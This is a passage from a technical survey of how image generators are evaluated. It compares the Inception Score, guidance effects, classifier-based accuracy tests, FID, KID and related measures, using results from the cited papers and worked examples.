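Suppose 80% of a model's 7s are plain and 20% are crossed, and the classifier gives the plain ones a probability of 0.95 of being a "7" and the crossed ones 0.60. With guidance weight w = 1, the share of crossed 7s falls to 0.2 × 0.60 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60), or 14%. With w = 4, it falls to 4%, and the average probability of "7" is 0.94, up from 0.88 without guidance. Guidance makes the label distributions more certain by reducing the share of images with lower class probabilities, so the Inception Score tends to rise as variety within the class falls.

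Dhariwal and Nichol measured this on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Their table includes recall and precision. Precision measures quality as the share of generated images that fall in the region of real ones.

| Diffusion model | Guidance | Inception Score | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives class labels | None | 101.0 | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Receives class labels | 1 | 186.7 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
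| Receives class labels | 10 | 283.9 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| No class labels | None | 39.7 | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| No class labels | 1 | 32.9 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| No class labels | 10 | 95.4 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

For the model with class labels, the score nearly triples as recall falls by half. Without guidance, this model has a score of 101.0, close to the 95.4 of the strongly guided model without labels, and their FIDs are also similar. But the unguided model has higher recall (0.63 compared with 0.44) and lower precision. Two trained networks can thus have roughly equal scores but clearly different balances of quality and diversity, as Ben-Yosef and Weinshall argued.

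Weak guidance lowered both the Inception Score and the precision of the model trained without labels. Dhariwal and Nichol noticed that, at this strength, the classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50%, although the pictures did not look like that class.

Because this kind of guidance follows a classifier, the rising score might simply mean that the pictures had learned to fool classifiers. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier to find out. They trained one network to predict the noise in a picture, and left out the class label in a random share of the training examples. When generating, the network makes one estimate with the label and one without, and the sampler combines them:

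guided estimate = (1 + w) × estimate with label − w × estimate without label

This exaggerates whatever the label contributes. The table shows their results on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps.

| Guidance w | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 7.27 |
| 0.1 | 106.1 | 4.53 |
| 0.3 | 158.5 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 208.0 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 298.0 | 7.86 |
| 2 | 377.4 | 15.93 |
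| 4 | 421.0 | 21.53 |

The pattern is the same as in BigGAN, so the score can rise in this way without using a classifier's gradients. At w = 4, the score is about two and a half times the 166 that Brock and colleagues report for real validation images of this size. Ho and Salimans observed that the strongly guided images were less varied and had saturated colours.

The unguided model and the one with w = 1 have almost the same FID, although their Inception Scores are 82.5 and 298.0. In this experiment, the two measures together show where a model lies on the curve better than either does alone. The guidance strength that gives the best FID also seems fairly stable. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024) reports its lowest FID, 3.21, at a strength equivalent to w = 0.3, with an Inception Score of 220.6 at 256 by 256 pixels.

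How much diversity is lost to guidance depends partly on the classifier. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compared an ordinary guiding classifier with one trained to resist small deliberate changes to images. As guidance strength increased from 0 to 4, precision with the ordinary classifier rose from 0.70 to 0.86 and recall fell from 0.65 to 0.37. With the robust classifier, precision rose to 0.89 and recall fell to 0.39, so both ended slightly higher than with the ordinary one.

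### Scores, precision and recall in 2026

A high Inception Score is not a reliable sign of high precision and low recall, as the large comparison by Yang and colleagues shows. It would be if generators differed only in their amount of truncation or guidance. Yang and colleagues recomputed all the measures on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels for 27 generator entries, none of them a GAN in the usual sense. The label "FD-loss" marks the generators they had trained further to bring the feature vectors of generated images closer to those of real ones.

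| Images | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 232.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| VAR-d30 | 304.6 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| PixNerd-XL | 318.8 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| DDT-XL | 309.3 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| RAE-XL | 261.0 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| pMF-L | 261.7 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| pMF-L with FD-loss | 309.2 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| pMF-H with FD-loss | 310.1 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

VAR-d30 and PixNerd-XL show the familiar pattern of a higher score, higher precision and lower recall than real photographs, as if they rarely produced unusual pictures. (Real photographs have a precision of only 0.75 because many of them fall outside the region covered by the reference images.) But six of the twelve entries with a score above 300 have a recall at least as high as that of real photographs. For example, DDT-XL matches their recall, and pMF-H with FD-loss exceeds it.

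RAE-XL and pMF-L differ by less than one point in Inception Score, but their recall is 0.67 and 0.56, a gap as large as the one Dhariwal and Nichol got by turning guidance on. Over all 27 entries, precision and recall have a correlation of about −0.8, which clearly shows the trade-off between quality and diversity. The Inception Score is only weakly correlated with either, at about 0.3 with recall and −0.2 with precision.

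Training pMF-L with FD-loss raised its Inception Score by 47 points. Precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76 and recall rose from 0.56 to 0.67, whereas truncation raises precision and lowers recall. The training used features from Inception and two other networks, so measures based on Inception may make the result look better than it is. This concern does not apply to DDT-XL, which reached a similar score and recall without FD-loss.

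A rising Inception Score with a worsening FID does not reliably indicate lost diversity. When Yang and colleagues trained a smaller pMF model on features from SigLIP, a network that matches images to text, its Inception Score rose from 254.6 to 399.4 and its FID worsened from 3.31 to 7.71, the same pattern that strong guidance produces. But the distance from real images, averaged over six networks, fell by more than half, and Yang and colleagues judged that the objects in the images were better structured.

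## Separate quality and diversity scores from a classifier trained on the same data

Because the Inception Score is ambiguous, Ben-Yosef and Weinshall measured quality and diversity separately. Their scores depend on a classifier, as the Inception Score does, but they train it on the same images as the GAN, so the method works for handwritten digits and other images that do not fit ImageNet's classes. Unlike the Inception Score, their scores also use the training images in the calculation.

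### The quality, diversity and combined scores

To measure the quality of a generated image, Ben-Yosef and Weinshall pass it through the classifier and take its feature vector from an inner layer. They then find the training image with the nearest feature vector. If the Euclidean distance between the two vectors is d, the quality of the image is

q = 1 − e^d / (e^d + a) = a / (e^d + a)

The positive constant a determines how quickly quality q falls with distance d, with q reaching 0.5 at d = ln a. With a = 100, for example, q is 0.93 at distance 2, 0.65 at distance 4 and 0.03 at distance 8. The quality of a set of images is the average of their q values.

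Diversity combines two terms. The term for within-class variety is one minus the average MS-SSIM, the similarity measure that Odena and colleagues used, over all pairs of generated images. For between-class variety, the classifier assigns each image to its most probable class. The term is the entropy H of the resulting class shares, divided by its maximum for N classes, ln N. Diversity is the geometric mean of the two terms, and the combined score is the geometric mean of quality and diversity:

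diversity = √( (1 − average MS-SSIM) × H / ln N )

combined score = √( quality × diversity )

Every score lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

Using only the most probable class keeps the classifier's uncertainty out of the diversity score. A generator that repeats one unreadable mark gets a diversity close to 0, because the classifier puts every copy in the same class. The new scores also distinguish between the previous section's two generators, which both had an Inception Score of 5. The one that draws five clear digits gets ln 5 / ln 10, or 0.70, for between-class variety. The one that draws ten ambiguous digits gets 1 if the classifier's guesses are spread evenly across the classes, and the quality score should reflect the ambiguity.

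### Results on two axes

Ben-Yosef and Weinshall used the scores to compare their GM-GAN with other GANs at different balances of quality and diversity. As in their test of the Inception Score, they varied the scaling factor σ after training, this time from 0.5 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. They trained each model ten times and plotted its average quality and diversity for CIFAR-10, STL-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

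On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the version of GM-GAN that uses class labels had both higher quality and higher diversity than AC-GAN at every σ. This is better evidence than a higher Inception Score because it rules out that GM-GAN only traded one for the other. Without class labels, an ordinary GAN had higher quality than GM-GAN at low values of σ but much lower diversity. Their similar Inception Scores on CIFAR-10 did not reflect this difference.

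One sentence in the paper reverses the effect of σ, describing the charts as showing an "ascending" quality score and a "descending" diversity score as σ increases. According to the caption to a figure of generated MNIST digits, quality falls and diversity rises. The paper's explanation of why a small σ improves quality agrees with the caption. The sentence is almost certainly a slip, and would be correct for decreasing σ.

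### Copies, pairs and class shares

The quality score is highest for exact copies of training images, which have d = 0 and score a / (1 + a). This maximum is 0.99 for a = 100 and always below 1, although the paper gives 1 as the top of the range. A new image almost always lies some distance from its nearest training image, so it scores lower, even if it is a real photograph from outside the training set. The scores also depend on a and on the scale of the chosen layer's features, so two papers' scores are comparable only if they use the same classifier, layer and value of a.

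The term for within-class variety has a different problem. Its formula averages over all pairs of images in the set, and most pairs contain images from different classes. With ten equally common classes, only a tenth of the pairs come from the same class. The table compares a generator that stores one training image per class with one that produces new, varied images at distance 2 from the nearest training image. It assumes that a is 100 and that any two different images have an MS-SSIM of 0.05.

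| Generator | Quality | 1 − average MS-SSIM | Diversity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stored training image per class | 0.990 | 0.855 | 0.925 | 0.957 |
| New, varied images | 0.931 | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.953 |

Complete within-class collapse lowers the first generator's diversity by only 0.05, and its perfect copies more than offset this in the combined score. With 100 classes, the drop would be even smaller. Averaging only over pairs from the same class, as Odena and colleagues did, would solve the problem, because the stored images would then have a diversity of 0.

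The between-class term rewards equal class shares even when the real data are uneven. In the earlier example, where the real classes make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the data, a generator that reproduces these shares gets 0.58, and one that drops the largest class gets 0.63. The Inception Score has the same fault. The fault matters little for the four datasets in the experiment because their classes are about equally large.

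The combined score again doesn't show the trade-off, since a generator with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.4 gets 0.6, the same as one with 0.6 for both. Ben-Yosef and Weinshall advise looking at the two scores separately and offer the combined one for cases that require a single number. They add that users can change the weight of each part to suit their application.

### GAN-train and GAN-test

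Other researchers have evaluated generated images by using them to train a classifier. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, defined two measures for generators that receive class labels:

- GAN-train is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained on generated ones.
- GAN-test is the accuracy on generated images of a classifier trained on real ones.

Suppose 20% of real 7s are crossed, but a generator draws only clear, plain ones. A classifier trained on its output might recognise only 80% of real 7s, so GAN-train would reveal the missing variety. GAN-test would not, because a classifier trained on real digits would recognise every generated 7. Shmelkov and colleagues point out that even a generator that had memorised a single training image would do very well on GAN-test. GAN-train also depends on quality, since a classifier learns little from illegible digits.

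Both measures need a reference, which is the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested on real images. On MNIST this was 99.3%, and SNGAN came close, with 99.0% for GAN-train and 99.2% for GAN-test. The gap was wider on harder datasets. In the table, the number after WGAN-GP is its parameter count, and PixelCNN++ is a non-adversarial model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

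| Dataset | Images | Inception Score | FID | GAN-train | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Real | 11.33 | 2.1 | 92.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGAN | 8.43 | 11.8 | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Real | 14.9 | 2.4 | 69.4% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGAN | 9.30 | 15.6 | 45.0% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | WGAN-GP, 10 million | 9.10 | 15.6 | 26.7% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | WGAN-GP, 2.5 million | 8.22 | 20.6 | 5.4% | 4.3% |
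| CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++ | 6.27 | 141.9 | 4.8% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | SNGAN | 12.3 | 34.4 | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | WGAN-GP | 11.3 | 35.8 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-100, SNGAN and the larger WGAN-GP have the same FID and almost the same Inception Score, but their GAN-train accuracies are 45.0% and 26.7%. PixelCNN++'s GAN-test accuracy is much higher than its GAN-train accuracy, which suggests that many of its images are recognisable but lack variety.

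On ImageNet, WGAN-GP gets 0.1% on both measures, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, although its Inception Score is close to SNGAN's. Its images may have had little to do with the classes requested. That would lower both accuracies without affecting the Inception Score, which doesn't compare Inception's prediction with the requested class. A small study with people suggests the same for CIFAR-100. Five volunteers compared pairs of images made for the same class by SNGAN and the smaller WGAN-GP, and found SNGAN's more realistic in 274 of 500 comparisons. This preference was not statistically significant, although GAN-test accuracy was 59.4% for SNGAN and 4.3% for WGAN-GP.

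Shmelkov and colleagues also tested whether the two measures respond to different faults, by altering real CIFAR-10 images and treating them as a generator's output. Using fewer images lowered GAN-train accuracy but not GAN-test. Scattering black and white dots over 1% to 20% of the pixels barely affected GAN-train, while GAN-test fell from 82% to 15%. GAN-train can therefore stay high despite an obvious loss of quality. They also added mild noise to the full training set and to a random 5,000 of its images. GAN-test was 95% for both, but GAN-train was 91% for the full set and 80% for the smaller one. FID rose only from 27.1 to 29.6, and its value alone does not distinguish a loss of quality from a loss of diversity.

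Training a classifier on increasing numbers of generated images also indicates how diverse they are, because accuracy soon stops rising if the generator repeats itself. On CIFAR-10, GAN-train accuracy stopped rising after 15,000 to 20,000 images from SNGAN and after about 5,000 from the older DCGAN.

Lesort and colleagues developed the same test in parallel and called the resulting accuracy "fitting capacity". They trained each generator eight times from different random starting points. On Fashion-MNIST, the ranking of the generators depended on whether one compared their best runs or their averages. An ordinary GAN's best run gave 84.4%, compared with 81.9% for a variational autoencoder's best run and 87.1% for real images. But some of the GAN's runs failed, so its mean was only 67.8%, while the autoencoder's was 80.8%.

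### The Classification Accuracy Score

Ravuri and Vinyals applied the idea to large ImageNet generators under the name Classification Accuracy Score. They note that researchers had discovered it independently at least four times. Their reasoning starts from Bayes' rule. A generator that receives class labels defines the probability of an image given its class, p(x|y). This and the class frequencies determine the probability of each class given an image, p(y|x), which a classifier estimates. If the generator matches the real data, a classifier trained on its images should therefore classify real photographs as accurately as one trained on real photographs.

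They tested this with the same procedure as in the truncation experiment, using a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. In 2019 this took about ten hours and $15 of rented computing. The table gives the results for BigGAN-deep, at the truncation setting with the highest accuracy, and for two non-adversarial models, VQ-VAE-2 and HAM.

| Images | Pixels | Inception Score | FID | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
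|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 256 × 256 | 331.8 | 2.47 | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 109.4 | 11.78 | 42.7% | 65.9% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 43.4 | 38.05 | 54.8% | 77.6% |
| Real | 128 × 128 | 165.4 | 1.61 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 71.3 | 4.22 | 40.6% | 64.4% |
| HAM | 128 × 128 | 17.0 | 46.05 | 54.1% | 77.3% |

At the larger size, BigGAN-deep's images cost the classifier 41.6% of its top-1 accuracy and 27.9% of its top-5 accuracy, relative to real images. (The abstract gives these two figures the wrong way round, and Borji repeats the error.)

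At both sizes, BigGAN-deep has much better Inception Scores and FIDs, but a classifier trained on the non-adversarial model's images performs much better than one trained on BigGAN-deep's. Ravuri and Vinyals conclude that these two measures are unsuitable for comparing GANs with other kinds of generator.

Their evidence against FID is weaker when only BigGAN-deep's truncation changes. They report a correlation of 0.16 between FID and top-1 accuracy over eight settings, but the figures in their table give −0.16. The correlation is weak only because of the setting of 2.0, where FID is poor but accuracy is still high. Without it, the correlation is −0.88, so accuracy rose as FID improved, whereas it generally fell as the Inception Score rose.

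The accuracy can also be broken down by class, which reveals failures that an Inception Score for the whole set cannot locate. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. It did slightly better than the classifier trained on real photographs for six classes, including red fox and strawberry. The classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images had no class with 0% accuracy, and it did better than the BigGAN-deep classifier in 87.6% of classes.

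### What explains a low accuracy

Shmelkov and colleagues list three possible causes of low GAN-train accuracy: missing variety, unrealistic images and images of the wrong class. The accuracy alone does not distinguish them. A high GAN-test accuracy makes the last two less likely, because it means that a classifier trained on real images assigns the generated ones to their intended classes. If GAN-test accuracy is also low, any of the three could be the cause.

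The low accuracy might also come from the classifier, which only approximates the p(y|x) that the generator implies. Ravuri and Vinyals checked this on CIFAR-10 with PixelCNN, which computes the probability of any image and so lets them calculate p(y|x) exactly with Bayes' rule. The exact method labelled 60.1% of real images correctly, and a classifier trained on PixelCNN's images labelled 64.0% correctly, so the low accuracy came from the generator, at least in this case.

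A high accuracy does not prove that a generator is good. A generator that memorises its training set matches the accuracy obtained with real images. In principle, a generator can even produce noise half the time without losing accuracy. For a real photograph x, the noise halves both p(x|y) and the overall probability p(x), so their ratio stays the same, and so does p(y|x). Accuracy also counts only the top guess, so it is the same whether the classifier gives the right class a probability of 1 or 0.51.

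### Text-to-image models in 2026

Researchers now use the same test on diffusion models. *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026), for instance, compares a ResNet-50 trained on real images from 100 ImageNet classes with one trained on generated images. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. With each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 on those images. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives each classifier's accuracy on new images from the same source as its training data.

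| Training images | Year of model | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on images from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Classifiers trained on images from newer models tended to be less accurate on real photographs, although these models follow prompts better and produce better-looking images. The last column shows that the classifiers did learn. They recognised nearly all of Qwen-Image's pictures, apparently because the pictures in each class differ so little that the task is easy.

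Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that the generated images had poor texture and fine detail. Classifiers trained on depth maps, which contain shapes but no texture, came closer to the results for real data. Many image generators work on compressed images, which lose some detail, but this explains little of the loss. When the team compressed and restored real photographs with the components of three models, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to about 70%.

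The prompt matters much more. In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on FLUX.2-klein images of 100 ImageNet classes. The classifiers reached 17.1% accuracy when the images came from simple prompts, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and 55.0% when the prompts were detailed captions of real photographs. Low accuracy may therefore mean that the prompts didn't specify enough variety, even though the generator could produce it.

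Guidance has a similar effect. The table also gives the share of generated images that a classifier trained on real photographs assigns to the intended class, which is in effect GAN-test. FLUX.2-klein and SD-Turbo are faster versions of the models listed below them, and SD-Turbo's training was partly adversarial.

| Generator | Share recognised | Accuracy of the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein | 83% | 17.1% |
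| Slower base model, default guidance | 79% | 23.6% |
| Slower base model, no guidance | 61% | 45.1% |
| SD-Turbo | 88% | 18.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, default guidance | 91% | 30.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, no guidance | 60% | 49.8% |

Removing guidance made fewer of the images recognisable, but classifiers trained on them were far more accurate. Here the two accuracies show the trade-off between quality and diversity.

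The choice of classifier can also change the ranking of generators. Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 2.1 beats the base model of FLUX.2-klein 49.8% to 45.1% when a ResNet-50 learns from the images. With a small vision transformer, a different type of network, it loses 22.9% to 25.4%. In 2018, however, Shmelkov and colleagues replaced their neural network with random forests, a much simpler method, and the four GANs they compared kept the same order.

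Bartkowiak and colleagues also compared common measures with classifier accuracy over 186 sets of generated images. Within families of related models, the Inception Score had a rank correlation of −0.34 with accuracy, so sets with higher scores tended to train slightly worse classifiers. FID had a correlation of −0.66, as desired, since lower FID is better. Recall, computed with features from the network DINOv3, had the strongest correlation, 0.87, though it was only 0.20 in the SDXL family. The sets are not independent, because they share prompts and random seeds.

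## Comparing generated with real images in one number: the Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images directly with real ones, using feature vectors from the same Inception network as the Inception Score. It avoids training a new classifier for every generator, which takes hours and requires class labels. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID because the Inception Score does not use real images. FID is still the standard measure for image generators.

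### From feature vectors to a distance

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the training images through Inception v3 and keep each image's feature vector from the last pooling layer, a list of 2,048 numbers.
2. Compute the mean of these vectors, μr, and their covariance matrix, Σr, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
3. Generate 50,000 images and compute their mean μg and covariance Σg in the same way.
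4. Compute the distance between the two sets of statistics:

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr( Σr + Σg − 2(Σr Σg)^½ )

Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. FID is 0 if the means and covariances are equal, and it grows as they differ more. The formula gives the square of the Fréchet distance between two Gaussians.

Two distributions are identical if every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Heusel and colleagues started from this fact but, "for practical reasons", used only the averages that determine the mean and the covariance. They then treated the features as Gaussian because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the least extra structure.

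### Equal distances for different faults

With only one feature, the covariance matrices shrink to the variances σr² and σg². The part of the formula inside the trace becomes σr² + σg² − 2σrσg, so

FID = (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)²

Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images. The table shows three generators.

| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
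| Shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Narrow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slightly shifted and slightly narrow | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

The first generator keeps all the variety of the real images, but every image is off by the same amount, as if each 7 carried the same smudge. The second produces images near the centre of the real ones, with only half their spread. An FID of 0.25 therefore does not show whether a generator's problem is quality or diversity. This can also happen with trained networks. The diffusion model of Ho and Salimans had nearly the same FID without guidance as with guidance strong enough to more than triple its Inception Score.

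Another problem is that the Gaussian assumption lets a generator get a perfect FID with few distinct images. Suppose images have a single feature, and its values across the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator that outputs only −1 and 1, equally often, matches both numbers, so its FID is 0 even though it makes just two images. With 2,048 features, a perfect FID requires at least 2,049 different images if no feature is redundant, because n images can vary along at most n − 1 dimensions. That is still far fewer than the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet. This may help explain why FID barely changed when Wu and colleagues added thousands of copies of three faces to a generator's training set.

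### What the real images add

A generator that stores one image per class can get a perfect Inception Score, but Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, point out that it will have a bad FID. An example with two digits and two features shows why. The first feature separates the digits. It averages −3 for 1s and 3 for 7s, with a standard deviation of 1 within each digit, which gives a variance of 10 over the whole set. The second feature measures slant and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both digits. If a generator stores one average 1 and one average 7, the variance of the first feature falls to 9 and that of the second to 0:

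FID = (√10 − √9)² + (1 − 0)² = 0.03 + 1 = 1.03

The Inception Score is about 2 for both the real digits and the two stored ones. Almost all of the FID comes from slant, which does not affect a digit's class.

Lucic and colleagues tested a different fault, the loss of whole classes. They split each of three datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) in two and treated one half as a generator's output, keeping only the first few of its ten classes. FID rose steeply as they removed more classes.

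Heusel and colleagues checked whether FID also responds to poor quality. They damaged CelebA faces in six ways, each in increasing steps: noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, black and white dots, and the replacement of up to 75% of the faces with ImageNet photographs. FID rose with every step. They also subtracted the Inception Score from its maximum, which should have given a number that rose too, but it fluctuated, stayed flat or fell. This is understandable for the ImageNet replacements, because adding photographs of a thousand kinds of object to a set of faces makes its label distributions clearer and more varied.

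FID does not penalise copying. Lucic and colleagues note that a "memory GAN", which stores all its training images, would score perfectly on both FID and the Inception Score. They therefore proposed also measuring precision and recall on synthetic images of triangles, where a program can calculate how far any generated image is from a proper triangle.

### Sample size and kernel distances

Even two samples of real images have an FID above 0. Lucic and colleagues compared 10,000 test images with repeated samples of 10,000 training images and got an average of 1.25 for MNIST, 2.27 for CelebA, 2.60 for Fashion-MNIST and 5.19 for CIFAR-10. The standard deviations between samples were only 0.02 or 0.03, so the excess is mainly a systematic error. Random errors in the means cannot cancel out, because the formula squares them. For one feature with variance σ², the squared difference between the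 means of two samples of N images averages 2σ²/N, and FID adds up such errors over 2,048 features.

Earlier work cited by Chong and Forsyth proved that no formula can remove this bias completely. Chong and Forsyth add that the size of the bias depends on the generator, as it does for the Inception Score. They reduce the bias by the same extrapolation and call the result FID∞.

Differences in tuning can be larger than this error. Lucic and colleagues trained seven kinds of GAN with many settings and found that nearly every kind could reach similar FIDs, given enough computing time to search for good settings. A record FID for a new GAN may therefore only mean that its developers searched longer. Lucic and colleagues ask researchers to report the distribution of results instead of the best one.

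Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed an alternative without the bias, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). It uses the same feature vectors but replaces the two Gaussians with a kernel k, a function that measures how alike two images are. KID is an estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

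The estimate is unbiased if the first two averages leave out each image's comparison with itself. For feature vectors a and b, the kernel in KID is (a·b/2048 + 1)³, which compares third moments as well as means and covariances. This kernel still could not distinguish the generator that outputs only −1 and 1 from the Gaussian, because both have a third moment of 0. A Gaussian kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two images grows, can in principle distinguish any two distributions.

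But an MMD still combines quality and diversity in one number. Suppose half the real 7s are plain and half are crossed, and the kernel is 1 for two 7s of the same kind and 0 for any other pair. A generator that draws only plain 7s gets 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. A generator that draws only scrawls, all different, gets 0.5 + 0 − 0, which is also 0.5.

CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, computes an MMD on CLIP features. *M3-Score* (2026), a method for assessing generated radiology images, measures fidelity with an MMD averaged over Gaussian kernels of several widths, and scores memorisation and coverage separately. But as the example with the 7s shows, missing variety can also cause a poor MMD.

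### Five measures tested on the same faults

*An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared several measures by altering sets of real images in known ways. The researchers worked with 2,000 images at a time from CelebA and LSUN Bedrooms, and computed every measure with a ResNet-34, trained on ImageNet, in place of Inception. Their version of the Mode Score subtracts the penalty for wrong class shares from the logarithm of the ordinary Inception Score, so the penalty does not cancel out as it does in the original Mode Score.

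They also included a nearest-neighbour test. It mixes equal numbers of real and generated images, then labels each image as real or generated to match its nearest neighbour. If the two sets follow the same distribution, about half the labels are correct. If the generator has copied every real image exactly, each image's nearest neighbour is its duplicate in the other set, so the accuracy is 0%.

To simulate mode dropping, Xu and colleagues sorted the training images into 50 clusters by similarity, then replaced one cluster after another with images from the remaining clusters. To simulate mode collapse, they replaced every image in a cluster with the cluster's centre. They also mixed in images from DCGAN in one test and copies of training images in another. The table shows whether each measure responded correctly.

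| Measure | Mode dropping | Collapse | DCGAN images among bedrooms | Copied images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | Hardly | Yes | No, it improved | No |
| Mode Score, modified | Hardly | Yes | No, it improved | No |
| FID | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MMD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Inception Score hardly changed even when almost all the clusters were gone. The clusters were kinds of face or bedroom, which ImageNet's classes do not distinguish, so their loss was harder to detect with the score than the loss of ImageNet classes would have been. The score's response to collapse is more surprising. Perhaps the images in a cluster had somewhat different label distributions, and replacing them with a single centre removed those differences.

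Xu and colleagues could detect copied training images with FID only by comparing two results. They computed each measure against the training images and against held-out real images, and the gap between the two results grew with the share of copies. The "memory GAN" would show such a gap, although its FID against the training images is perfect.

Of the five measures, only the nearest-neighbour test hints at the kind of fault, if one looks at its accuracy for real and generated images separately. For typical GANs, most real images and most generated images had a generated image as their nearest neighbour. Xu and colleagues concluded that the generators produced the common kinds of image but that their output clustered around a few typical examples. They recommended the nearest-neighbour test and MMD, and also judged FID a good measure.

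### Lower FID from matching ImageNet classes

In these tests, FID did better than the Inception Score on faces and bedrooms, but it still relies on a network trained to recognise ImageNet's classes. Its feature vectors come from a layer only one linear step away from the class predictions. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed how strongly this affects FID by changing only which StyleGAN2 images they counted.

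In their first experiment, they counted how often Inception assigned real images to each class. They then drew generated images, discarding any whose class already had enough images, until both sets had the same class frequencies. This lowered FID by about 10% on five datasets.

In the second experiment, they generated 250,000 images and used a program to choose a weight for each one that would make FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 images according to these weights. The table shows the results of both experiments for faces. The other three rows use the same formula with features from other networks, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

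| Network | Random images | Class frequencies matched | Weights chosen to lower FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 | 3.85 |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.64 |

FID fell by two-thirds, normally a breakthrough, but the images did not look clearly better. Images with the highest weights had visible flaws about as often as those with the lowest. The distance based on CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, fell by only 4%. On the other four datasets, FID fell by 42% to 72%. KID improved just as misleadingly, so removing the Gaussian assumption does not help if the network stays the same.

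ResNet-50 was also trained on ImageNet's classes, and the distance computed with it fell by 37%. This weakens an earlier argument by Lucic and colleagues for using Inception. They had found a rank correlation of 0.9 between FIDs computed with Inception and with VGG, another ImageNet classifier, but two networks trained on the same classes may share the same fault.

The same distortion can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator contains a network trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 on faces, at settings where the two had similar FID and recall. Projected FastGAN's faces were more distorted, and its CLIP distance was much worse. Presumably its discriminator led it to match the accessories and backgrounds that ImageNet classes describe.

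Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful for spotting failed training runs, tracking the progress of a run and comparing settings of the same model. They warn against relying on it to compare models with different architectures or training methods, and most published comparisons are of this kind.

### Human judgement and DINOv2 features

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues tested such comparisons on a large scale in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023). They generated images with 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, LSUN Bedrooms or FFHQ faces. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers, each judging whether a single image was real or generated. The team considered a model's images more realistic the more often people misjudged them.

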